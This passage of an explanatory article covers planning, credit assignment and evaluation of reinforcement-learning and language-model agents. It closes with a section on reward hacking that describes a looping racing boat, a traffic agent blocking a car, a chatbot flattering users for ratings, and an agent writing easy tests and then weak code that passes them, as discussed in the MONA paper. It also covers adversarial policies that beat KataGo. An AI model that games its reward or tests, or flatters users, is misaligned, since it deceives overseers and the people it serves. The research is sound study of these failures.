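A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To turn the model into an agent, developers add a program that carries out commands. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes some reasoning and a command. The program runs the command and adds the result to the record. This cycle is called a turn.

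In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a simple setup in which the model pressed coloured buttons to collect reward. The model could write up to 256 tokens per turn and had to include a choice such as "ACTION=green". If the program found no valid choice in the text, it pressed a random button.

The model picks each token by probability, without comparing rewards. This may look short-sighted, but the probabilities can reflect events many turns later, much as stored values do in the snack problem. Long-run value can enter in three places:

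- **Training** can make commands that tend to lead to success more likely.
- **Written reasoning** can compare the consequences of several commands before the model commits to one.
- **An outer search**, run by a separate program, can try several commands in a simulator or a copy of the environment and pick the one with the best result.

Searching over reasoning is much safer than searching over commands, because some commands, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A program can delete a line of reasoning and try another, which only takes more computation.

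### One result for many turns

The simplest training signal is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, received a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a maths or coding problem and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that simple rules checked the answers, for example by running the code, and that the model also earned reward for using the right format. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. It then makes every token in the answer more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if below.

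Suppose an agent has ten turns to fix a bug. On turn 3, it either reads the error log, after which it succeeds 60% of the time, or guesses the cause, after which it succeeds 20% of the time. It does each equally often, so it succeeds 40% of the time overall. In one attempt, it reads the log but makes a typing mistake on turn 9 and fails. Its reward of 0 is 0.4 below average, so training discourages its actions on all ten turns, including the decision to read the log. In another attempt, it guesses correctly, and training encourages the guess.

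Over many attempts, these errors average out. Reading the log earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 on average, and guessing earns 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. About ten attempts of each kind are enough to distinguish this difference from luck. But if reading the log raised the success rate only from 40% to 44%, the agent would need about 1,200 of each. Researchers call this difficulty the credit-assignment problem. It gets worse as tasks get longer, because each turn tends to matter less and each attempt takes more computation.

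A process reward scores each step. If it equalled the change in the agent's chance of success, reading the log would earn +0.2 every time and the typing mistake would earn −0.6. The agent would no longer have to work out from the final result which turn caused a failure, but someone would have to estimate the chance of success before and after each step.

### Scoring each step

DeepSeek's researchers tried process rewards early in the project and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises their reasons. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and its correctness is hard to judge. If a trained model does the judging, the agent learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and retraining the judge complicates training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers' own report, acknowledges that such judges are good at ranking finished answers and can help guide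 a search, but in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra computing.

They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero. A language model can choose among tens of thousands of tokens at each point, compared with about 30 moves in a typical chess position. The researchers had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags for the search to use, and trained a second model to estimate the value of each step. This second model was hard to train, so the system couldn't keep improving through its own searches.

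These early attempts by one team don't rule out either method. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into training on problems with checkable answers, so that the model also learns from the alternatives it explored.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, avoid having to judge whether a step is correct. They score it by progress:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

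Correctness is not quite the right thing to reward, because a repetitive or even incorrect step can help a model find the answer. Rewarding the chance of success after a step is also wrong, because that chance depends partly on what it was before the step. In one example, one step lowers the chance by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. If the first started from 0.60 and the second from 0.30, they end at 0.55 and 0.50. A search that ranks steps by the final chance would rank the first step higher, even though it made success less likely.

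The chance of success also depends on which model finishes the answer. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover. If the prover is the model being trained, its progress scores add nothing, because standard training already credits steps that way on average. The researchers therefore use a different prover, such as one that makes K attempts and keeps the best.

Suppose a step raises the trained model's chance of success from 2% to 6%. This progress of 0.04 is easy to miss among estimation errors. A prover with 16 attempts succeeds 28% of the time before the step and 63% after it, so the same step scores 0.35. With 1,000 attempts, the prover almost always succeeds from either point, and the score falls to about 0. A prover that is too weak fails from both points, so the score is also about 0. The best prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train.

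Setlur and colleagues tested this on maths problems with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Adding progress rewards to the outcome reward made training five to six times as sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Earlier automated process rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. The prover's chance of success resembles the potential in potential-based shaping. However, training credits each step only with its own progress, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply.

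For an agent that issues commands, each turn is a natural step, which removes one of DeepSeek's difficulties. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent ways to assign credit by turn. Feng and colleagues proposed the first in 2025. It groups turns that began in the same situation in different attempts, so that training can compare what followed each command. In the bug example, it would take attempts that had reached the same error message and compare what happened after the agent read the log with what happened after it guessed. This removes the effect of luck in earlier turns, but not in later ones. The second method, from 2026, assigns credit by milestones.

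Rewards for each turn aren't always necessary. Li and colleagues' agent received extra reward for progress in three of four environments. In the fourth, a text game about household chores called ALFWorld, it was rewarded only for finishing the task. Its success rate in familiar rooms still rose from 37.9%, the best result before reinforcement learning, to 54.3%. However, the agent made at most nine decisions per task, so each final reward had to account for only a few decisions.

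### Knowing the best action and not taking it

The button task tests whether a model explores. An agent that knew each button's average reward could pick the button with the highest average. Until an agent knows the averages, trying a new button has long-run value beyond the immediate reward, because the agent can use what it learns on every later turn.

Schmied and colleagues gave three Gemma 2 models 50 turns to choose among ten buttons. On average, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons, and the two larger ones tried 65%. They mostly stopped exploring after about ten turns and kept pressing the best button they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in the record, even if its reward was low, but the largest mostly did not.

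The researchers then asked the largest model to follow a standard method for such problems, the upper confidence bound. Like the selection score in tree search, it adds a bonus for options the agent has rarely tried. The model wrote out the method, calculated the scores and then chose. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. But even in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, while 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the second figure at 64%.)

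Written reasoning doesn't guarantee a far-sighted choice, even when it contains the right answer. Reinforcement learning narrowed this gap but didn't close it. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried 12% more of the buttons. A bonus of 1 for each untried button during training further raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%. When the researchers made the largest model try every button at the start, it chose almost as well as the standard method, which suggests that it could use information well but didn't explore enough on its own.

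Training also helped in noughts and crosses, where each move does affect what happens next. The smallest model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong tree-search program, the model lost almost every game before training and drew on average afterwards.

These are small models by the standards of 2026, and Schmied and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones need testing. Models trained to reason may explore somewhat better. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found that, in a game about combining elements, DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance and repeated combinations less often than ordinary language models did. DeepSeek-R1 still seemed to explore less effectively than people or OpenAI's o1.

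### Is reasoning different from planning?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that a language model's step-by-step reasoning amounts to taking whichever action looks best locally. They call this reasoning and contrast it with planning, which evaluates where each action leads. They support the distinction with three propositions:

- **Step scores can fail without limit.** If a score favours action a over action b, there is an environment in which a leads to nothing and b leads to a reward of any size, one step later.
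- **Keeping more options open doesn't solve this.** Beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial plans. If it keeps eight, and nine worthless first actions score 1 while the only good one scores 0, it discards the good one before reaching its reward.
- **A little lookahead can solve it.** In the environment from the first proposition, an agent that simulates one action further sees the reward and chooses b.

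Lookahead has the same weakness past the last step it simulates. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues show that an agent that simulates k steps can miss one large reward every k + 1 steps. With two steps of lookahead, it can miss 16 such rewards in a 50-step task.

The proofs are sound, but they allow the scores to contain no information about the future. An agent that chooses one step at a time can still be far-sighted if its scores reflect long-run value, as in the snack problem. The propositions therefore apply to a language model only if its preferences don't reflect later results. Training on outcomes shifts those preferences towards actions that led to success.

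To test the idea, Wang and colleagues had agents answer questions by following links through a network of facts. To name the birthplace of a film's director, for example, an agent would go from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. Every network contained a path to the answer, and the agent could see where each link led. Most of the diagnosis used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

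They also looked for myopic traps, which are first steps that score well locally but make the answer unreachable or much further away. Their planner, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each step, it runs 16 simulations up to three steps deep, and a language model compares whole simulated paths. The agent then takes one step and plans again. The last three columns below show the share of questions answered correctly in each of three sets, averaged over four language models and two agent designs.

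| Method | Falls into the trap | Recovers after its first error | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best step score | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

FLARE also let a small model compete with a much larger one. In one agent design, LLaMA 8B using FLARE answered 73.9% of the CWQ questions, while GPT-4o choosing actions by step scores answered 68.6%.

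The trap rates are less informative than the accuracy figures because Wang and colleagues picked the traps partly for their high step scores, so an agent that follows step scores would choose them often. Beam search chose more traps than the simplest method but still answered more questions correctly.

The strongest evidence against a general divide between reasoning and planning comes from the paper's own test in ALFWorld. An agent that reasoned before each command without special training completed 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a model trained to think with reinforcement learning completed 77.4% without any outer search, less than one task short of the FLARE result in a test of 200. Wang and colleagues credit the trained model with partial lookahead.

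Newer models also complete far longer tasks than this account would suggest. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate falls to 50%. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, from 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May 2026 it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A model that usually made a fatal mistake in its first few steps could not complete half of such long tasks.

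METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The time horizon also doesn't measure how a model chooses actions. Many of the tasks involve software, where an agent can often test its work and undo mistakes, so success may depend as much on recovering from errors as on foreseeing them.

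### Thinking as an action

Reasoning takes time and earns no reward, so it isn't obvious why training on outcomes would encourage it. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, treat each thought as an action that changes only the agent's internal state. Each thought still uses up a step, so the agent discounts later rewards by one extra step.

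The best possible policy provably never thinks if rewards are never negative and some reward is always reachable. An agent with perfect knowledge would immediately take any good action that thinking could lead it to. But thinking can still help while the agent is learning.

Suppose the agent in the snack problem has two internal states. In its usual state, it would take the snack at S and go back from B. A thought moves it to a careful state, in which it would always choose the best action. At S, taking the snack returns 1. Working without thinking returns 0.81, because the agent would go back from B and then take the snack. Thinking first returns 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so the agent learns to think.

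In the same round of learning, the agent also learns to continue from B in its usual state, provided it already finishes at C. Working immediately is then worth the full 8.1, so in the next round the agent stops thinking at S. Hanna and Corrado found the same pattern in a ten-square corridor. The agent first learned to think everywhere that its usual policy was bad, then only far from the goal, and finally not at all.

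Training therefore favours a thought only if it brings out better behaviour that the agent already has in some form. Language models are likely to have such behaviour because they have learned from huge amounts of text, much of it containing worked solutions. Schmied and colleagues' results fit the theory. Their smallest model did barely as well with reinforcement learning but no written reasoning as it did with written reasoning but no reinforcement learning. Doubling its output limit to 512 tokens during training let it match a trained model more than four times its size.

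A language model may always need to think, since it keeps encountering new problems. The theory doesn't specify what the thoughts contain. They might simulate consequences, recall a useful rule or break up a calculation. But the theory does show that an agent can learn to reason because reasoning leads to later rewards, so a designer can't assume that a trained model's reasoning is only about the next step.

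### When to look again

An agent also has to decide how many actions to take before it checks the results. Checking less often saves time, but mistakes can build up. Labiosa and Hanna's gate chose between plans of different lengths, and Li and colleagues trained a language model to make a similar choice itself.

The agent PACE uses a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Each time it looks at its environment, it predicts eight actions and chooses whether to carry out one, two, four or all eight. It doesn't write out any reasoning. It has a limited number of looks, such as 6 in Sokoban and 15 in a sliding-tile puzzle, and fails if it uses them up before finishing.

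If 30% of episodes reach a risky situation where looking sooner raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, choosing well raises overall success by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. The baseline below is the same trained model forced to carry out a fixed number of actions each time, using the number that worked best in the test.

| Setting | Best fixed number | PACE | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
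| Sliding puzzle | 45.3% | 60.9% | 15.6 |
| Sokoban | 32.8% | 35.9% | 3.1 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 45.7% | 54.3% | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 38.5% | 48.7% | 10.3 |
| ScienceWorld, short tasks | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |
| ScienceWorld, medium tasks | 58.2% | 69.1% | 10.9 |
| ScienceWorld, long tasks | 44.3% | 57.4% | 13.1 |

PACE also looked less often on average in every setting. In medium-length ScienceWorld tasks, it carried out all eight actions 82.9% of the time but beat the agent that always carried out all eight by 20 points, so the few times it stopped early seem to have mattered a great deal.

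The comparison somewhat favours PACE, because the model was trained to vary the number rather than use a fixed one. Before reinforcement learning, the same model with the best fixed number solved 34.4% of Sokoban levels, only 1.5 points less than PACE.

Asking a model to choose for itself is less reliable than training it. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Terra to choose, its success rate in Sokoban was 57.8%, compared with 43.8% for the best fixed number. In short ScienceWorld tasks, however, its success rate was 46.3%, compared with 58.2% for the best fixed number.

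### Searching when actions can't be undone

In one of Li and colleagues' Sokoban examples, an agent makes four moves without looking, miscounts the pushes, and drives a box into a corner, which makes the level unsolvable. PACE looks again after the risky push and then makes several safe moves in a row. Looking more often helps only if the agent looks before the irreversible move.

An outer search has a bigger problem because it has to try actions to compare them. With 16 simulations of three steps, FLARE can simulate 48 steps for each one it takes, or 480 for a ten-step task. In a network of facts, this only uses computation. Wang and colleagues report that FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on average with its two measures for reducing computation. Without the limit on which actions it considers, it needed about 61,000 to reach the same accuracy.

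On a live website, the same search could place orders or delete files. If one trial action in a hundred had an effect the agent couldn't reverse, 480 trial actions would have a 99% chance of causing at least one such effect. Even harmless actions require many page loads if the site can't return to an earlier page state. Before its tenth step, the agent would have to repeat the first nine steps for each of 16 simulations and then try three more, for a total of 192 page loads.

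The agent could predict the results of its commands instead of trying them, but then it depends on a learned world model, whose errors compound as they do in robot planners. For software work, developers can often give the agent a disposable copy of the files, where it can try several changes, test each one and keep the best. On a live site, the agent can include steps that only read information in its search, and check any purchase, message or deletion separately before carrying it out.

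## Testing whether the agent copes with change

An agent with a high score may have learned how its environment works, or only which actions led to reward in the past. Agents of both kinds behave alike until something changes, so a tester can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time: a reward, a transition (which state follows an action), or the states the agent encounters.

### Changing a reward

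Suppose the agent has learned the correct values for the snack problem without the option of going back from B. The reward for finishing then falls from 10 to 0.5. Working now returns 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, so the agent should take the snack, which still gives 1.

A planner that is told of the change replaces one entry in its world model, compares 0.405 with 1, and takes the snack at once. A Q-learner has to find out from experience. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimates change like this:

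| Passes since the change | Q(S, work) | Q(B, continue) | Q(C, finish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.86 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 2.05 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The estimate for working doesn't change for two passes, and it drops below 1 only on the tenth. By then the agent has lost about 6 units of reward compared with taking the snack each time. An agent that stores only action probabilities has no estimate to correct, so it keeps choosing to work until further training makes that choice less likely.

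Slow adaptation is normal for these agents and indicates a fault only in an agent that is supposed to plan. However, the planner adapted faster partly because it was told the new reward. If it has to discover the reward itself and halves the error in its estimate on each pass, it needs four passes to adapt.

A stricter test separates learning about the change from using that knowledge. The tester runs the agent from C for a while, so that it experiences the new reward, then returns it to S with learning switched off. The planner takes the snack, but the Q-learner chooses to work, however long it practised at C, because it updates its estimate for working only when it works.

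This design comes from outcome devaluation, the experiment with lever-pressing rats described in the first section. Experimenters withhold the food during the final test so that the rat can't learn during the test that pressing no longer brings food it wants. A tester switches off an agent's learning for the same reason. Simon and Daw (2011), in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, note that whether a rat keeps working for devalued food depends on the task and on which parts of its brain are damaged.

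### Changing a transition

Suppose the reward is 10 again, but continuing from B now ends the episode with nothing. A planner that knows this gives working a value of 0 and takes the snack. The Q-learner needs six passes to learn to do the same.

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, falls between stored values and a world model. The agent stores how often it expects to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted, and stores the rewards separately. The snack problem attaches its rewards to actions, so it is simplest here to count actions instead of states:

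Q(s, a) = sum over all later actions of (expected discounted count × immediate reward)

The counts include the action itself, so for working in S they are 1 for working, 0.9 for continuing and 0.81 for finishing. Finishing has a reward of 10, which gives working a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If that reward falls to 0.5, the agent recalculates the value as 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 and takes the snack without simulating anything. But if continuing from B no longer lets the agent finish, the count of 0.81 is out of date. The agent has to relearn it from experience, which takes six passes with a learning rate of 0.5, as many as the Q-learner needs.

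The counts also hold only if the agent keeps behaving as before, so even a change in rewards can lead it to choose badly. Suppose B has a side exit that the agent never uses because it gives no reward. Then the reward for finishing falls to 0.5 and the reward for the side exit rises to 20. The counts for working don't include that exit, so the agent still scores working at 0.405 and takes the snack. A planner would find the exit's return of 0.9 × 20 = 18.

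### Fast changes and noisy rewards

How much a world model helps depends on how rewards change. Simon and Daw analysed an action that leads with equal probability to one of two states, whose rewards drift over time. A model-based learner tracks the two rewards separately and averages them. A model-free learner sees one or the other after each action, so to this learner the difference between them is just more noise. The variance of the error in the best available estimate is

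model-based: ( σ√(σ² + 4ε²) + σ² ) / 2

model-free: ( σ√(σ² + 4ε² + d²) + σ² ) / 2

σ measures how fast the rewards drift, ε how noisy each observed reward is, and d how far apart the two states' rewards are. With d = 1 and σ = 0.3, the model-free variance is about twice the model-based variance when ε is 0.1 (0.20 against 0.10), but the model-free variance is only about 10% larger when ε is 1 (0.38 against 0.35). A model therefore helps most when rewards change quickly and are observed with little noise. Simulations of random eight-state problems showed the same pattern.

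People seem to adjust in the same direction. Simon and Daw analysed 50 people who each made 500 choices in a game with four states. Those whose rewards drifted faster relied less on model-free learning, and those whose rewards were noisier relied less on planning, though the evidence for the second effect was weak (p = 0.035). A test therefore works better with a large change and little noise in the rewards, since noise can hide the difference between a planner and an agent with stored values.

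### World models that fail the test

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation test, or LoCA, which applies the stricter reward test to artificial agents. The environment has two exits, with rewards of 4 and 2, and the agent trains until it heads for the first exit from almost everywhere. The reward at the first exit then drops to 1. For a while, the agent always starts inside a zone around that exit. It can't leave the zone any other way, so the new reward is the only one it sees. If it can use what it has learned, it should then head for the second exit from everywhere outside the zone.

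In the original version, the agent then trains across the whole environment. Its regret is the number of training steps it needs, weighted by how often it still fails to reach the better exit. An agent that adapts perfectly has a regret of 0. The table compares each method's regret on a small grid with its regret when learning the new task from scratch.

| Agent | Regret from scratch | Regret after the change |
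|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| World model, all values recomputed at every step | 7,290 | 0 |
| One-step model, only the current state's value updated | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two-step model, same updating | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five-step model, same updating | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The last two models predict where the agent will be several steps later, which depends on how it behaves in between. They learned a new task faster than the one-step model but adapted far more slowly. The five-step model gained nothing from its earlier training.

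Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, which combines tree search with a learned model, on a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. Its best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for a standard model-free method. That is a clear improvement, but still far from 0 for such a simple task. Doubling the number of simulations per action made little difference.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) turned LoCA into a pass-or-fail test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent passes if it reaches nearly the best possible return from all starting states while still learning only inside the zone. They tested PlaNet, which plans each action with a learned model, and DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. Both agents learned the original task but failed to adapt.

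Wan and colleagues identified four causes of failure:

1. The agent updates stored values only for the states it is visiting, so values elsewhere stay out of date. They believe this partly explains MuZero's result.
2. The model's predictions assume the old policy, as with the multi-step models above.
3. The agent keeps training its model on old data that contradict the new reward.
4. The agent discards the old data, and its neural network forgets the parts of the environment it no longer visits.

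Fixing the third cause can worsen the fourth. Suppose an agent's memory holds 1,000 visits to the first exit, each with a reward of 4. After 1,000 more visits with a reward of 1, a model trained on all of them predicts 2.5, still above the reward of 2 at the other exit. The agent needs more than 2,000 visits with the new reward before it prefers the other exit. Clearing the memory corrects that prediction, but doing so made DreamerV2's reward predictions for the rest of the environment useless.

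A simple change to the memory avoids this problem. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues delete the oldest records only from the neighbourhood of each new one. Records of new visits to the first exit then replace those of old visits to the same place and leave everything else intact. With this memory, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all adapted. On the hill-climbing task, the Dyna version kept about 30,000 records instead of 4.5 million. However, the researchers changed only rewards, and on the arm task a goal was about 25 actions away on average. If transitions changed too, the distances that define a neighbourhood would have to be relearned.

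One of their results and one of Wan's show how scores on such tests can mislead. On a small grid, two agents with large ordinary memories came close to the best return after the change, then got worse again as the old records ran out. A tester who measured only once, near that peak, would have concluded that they had adapted. In Wan and colleagues' grid test, two model-based agents that failed to adapt scored lower than a model-free one, which still walked to the first exit and collected 1. The model-based agents mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing. A tester should therefore look at where the agent goes as well as what it earns.

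### Unfamiliar states

An agent in a state it has never seen has to generalise from similar ones. If it uses a reactive policy, it generalises about which action to take. If it uses stored values, it generalises about how much reward will follow, and if it uses a world model, about what each action does. The effects of actions are often the easiest of these to generalise. For example, a wall blocks movement in every maze, but the best direction from a given square depends on the whole layout.

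In *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) give a theorem along these lines for deterministic problems with known rewards. It compares two ways to narrow down the possible optimal values, given a set of possible environments and some recorded transitions. The first discards every environment that contradicts the records and keeps the optimal values of the rest. The second discards only the values that violate the Bellman equation on those records. The second method never leaves a smaller set of values than the first, and sometimes leaves a larger one. If the environments share no structure, so that any action might lead anywhere, the two sets are the same.

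The experiment used mazes of nine squares. The training data covered every possible move in mazes with one wall, plus varying amounts of data from the test mazes, which had two walls. All the agents chose reactively, using stored values. Some learned these values directly from the data, and others learned them from runs simulated by a learned model, starting from states in the data. An agent failed if most of its 30 training runs produced the wrong choice in any square.

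| Data from the two-wall mazes | Values from records | Values from one-step simulations | Values from ten-step simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Only the moves along the path to the goal | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Only the moves from the furthest square | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| None | Failed | Failed | Failed |

For one square in the second row, the records included only moving right, which was the correct move. Moving up from that square is better in every one-wall maze, so the agent that learned from records generalised the wrong preference. The model instead generalised the effect of walls and could predict the results of the unrecorded moves.

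The last row shows the limit of background planning. The simulations started only from recorded states, so they never visited a two-wall maze. Young and colleagues point out that planning at decision time would help, because the agent could simulate from the new state. Its benefit would still depend on how well the model generalises. In an open grid with no shared structure to learn, their model did worse than replaying the records, and the gap widened as the grid grew.

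Zhao's 2025 thesis on brain-inspired planning describes two agents designed to generalise better by attending only to the parts of a scene that matter for their current intention. The second, Skipper, also splits a long task into shorter ones. Zhao reports that the first agent's design improved performance well outside the training tasks and that Skipper copes better with unfamiliar conditions.

When an agent does badly in new states, it helps to measure its model's predictions separately from its choices. If the predictions are accurate but the choices are poor, the problem is probably in how the agent uses its model. If the predictions are also poor, planning with the model won't help.

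### Flawed values and more search

An opponent can also deliberately lead an agent into unfamiliar states. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program plays so badly that amateurs beat it, but against KataGo it steers the game towards a position where KataGo's stones form a large ring, then captures them. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

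KataGo's network misjudges these positions. Looking ahead with tree search helps, but KataGo still lost most games even with very large searches. It lost every game without search and 97.3% with 4,096 simulations per move, which is already far more than it needs to beat the best humans. In 50 games at each setting, it lost 82% with a million simulations per move and 72% with 10 million. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

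Search can be such a weak remedy partly because the network also determines where to search. In the selection formula from the section on planning, with c = 1, suppose the search has settled on an action with an average result of 0.9. An untried alternative with a prior of 0.01 gets its first simulation after about 8,100 visits to that state. With a prior of 0.001, it takes about 810,000. Searching deeper also takes many more simulations. Even if a search considered just three moves at each turn, going from 4,096 simulations to 10 million would extend it by only about seven moves.

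In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the flaw instead. They tested KataGo networks whose developer had added examples of the ring positions to the training data. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other, and built a new program on a transformer in case the usual type of network caused the flaw. They trained new opponents against each defence.

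| Defence | Opponent | Simulations per move | Games the defender lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added examples (May 2024 network) | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same as above | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against some new opponent, usually through another version of the ring. But the third and fourth rows show that more search can be enough. Using eight times as many simulations nearly eliminated one opponent's wins, while the opponent from the last round still won 42% of games after a further 16-fold increase. The value of extra search depends on the flaw, especially on how soon a simulation reaches a result that contradicts the network.

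The newest networks in these Go results are from May 2024, so the results don't show how programs from 2025 and 2026 would perform. Muppidi and colleagues' 2026 experiments on search don't show this either, because they report average scores, and KataGo's average play was superhuman all along.

A designer can still use this method by retesting the agent's known failures at several search budgets. If the failures disappear with a few times more search, a larger budget may be the simplest fix, but if they decline as slowly as KataGo's did, the values need retraining. Tests after retraining should look for new failures rather than repeat the old ones, because the added examples protected KataGo completely against the original opponent but not against retrained versions of it. Where there is no opponent, a program can search for starting states in which the agent predicts a much higher return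 than it then collects.

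## Checking that the reward asks for what is wanted

KataGo lost to weak opponents because its network misjudged some positions. Its reward was right, since the rules of Go define exactly what counts as a win. Outside games, a designer usually has to write a reward that only approximates what people want. An agent can then pass every test in the last section and still behave badly, because it is good at collecting a reward for the wrong behavior.

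Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer did not want. An agent can do this by collecting the same small reward over and over. It can also take several steps that each look harmless but together produce a reward it hasn't earned, which is much harder for a person to spot.

### A race the boat never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand that the goal is to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

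The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The bicycle agent that rode in circles was in the same kind of loop. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that isn't potential-based, so the points could change which policy is best. If they were turned into changes in potential, the agent would gain nothing from the loop, but someone would also have to add a reward for finishing, because without one every course of action would be equally good.

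A longer horizon can make such a loop more attractive. Suppose circling the lagoon earns 3 points every ten seconds, while racing earns 60 points in three minutes and then ends the episode. An agent that counts only the next three minutes will race, because circling would earn it 54 points, but one that counts the next ten minutes will circle, because that would earn it 180.

Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem, but other hacks are less obvious. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the boat's problem.

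### Stronger agents can do more damage

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine wrong rewards in four simulated environments, then scored the agents on the true reward. One environment was road traffic, where the designer might want short commutes and little acceleration. A reward can include both aims but weight them badly. It can measure an aim by the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. It can also cover too little, such as only some of the roads.

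Rewarding average speed can keep a driver from ever getting home, even though average speed seems a reasonable substitute for commute time. Suppose one of ten cars is waiting to join a motorway. If it joins, all ten travel at 20 metres a second. If it waits forever, nine travel at 25 and one stands still, which raises the average to 22.5.

Pan and colleagues found this behaviour in their simulation. Controllers with small networks let the car join, while those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road. In several environments, more capable agents scored higher on the wrong reward and lower on the true one. Sometimes the true reward fell sharply once the agent passed a certain capability level. A reward that works well with a small model may therefore fail with a larger one, and testing the small model may not reveal the problem.

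*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a similar effect in language models that learn from people's preferences. It treats the learned reward as a mixture:

reward = α × true acceptability + (1 − α) × irrelevant feature

The irrelevant feature might be a confident tone. With α = 0.7, an answer with acceptability 0.8 and confidence 0.2 gets a reward of 0.62. An answer with acceptability 0.6 and confidence 0.9 gets 0.69, so training favours the worse answer. The paper also gives an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked like a good predictor beforehand.

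Training favours overestimated answers, much as a planner favours overestimated plans. Suppose the reward ranks 99% of a model's answers correctly, but the other 1% are bad answers that get the highest reward. If a program picks the highest-reward answer out of ten, it has about a 10% chance of picking a bad one. If it picks from 300, the chance is 95%.

### Near-sighted training with far-sighted approval

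In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a better rating needs only one step. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might write easy tests and then write poor code that passes them.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. Multi-step hacks are harder to notice because there are many more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and early steps can weaken the checks on later ones. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore looked for a training method that doesn't depend on detecting the hack.

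Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

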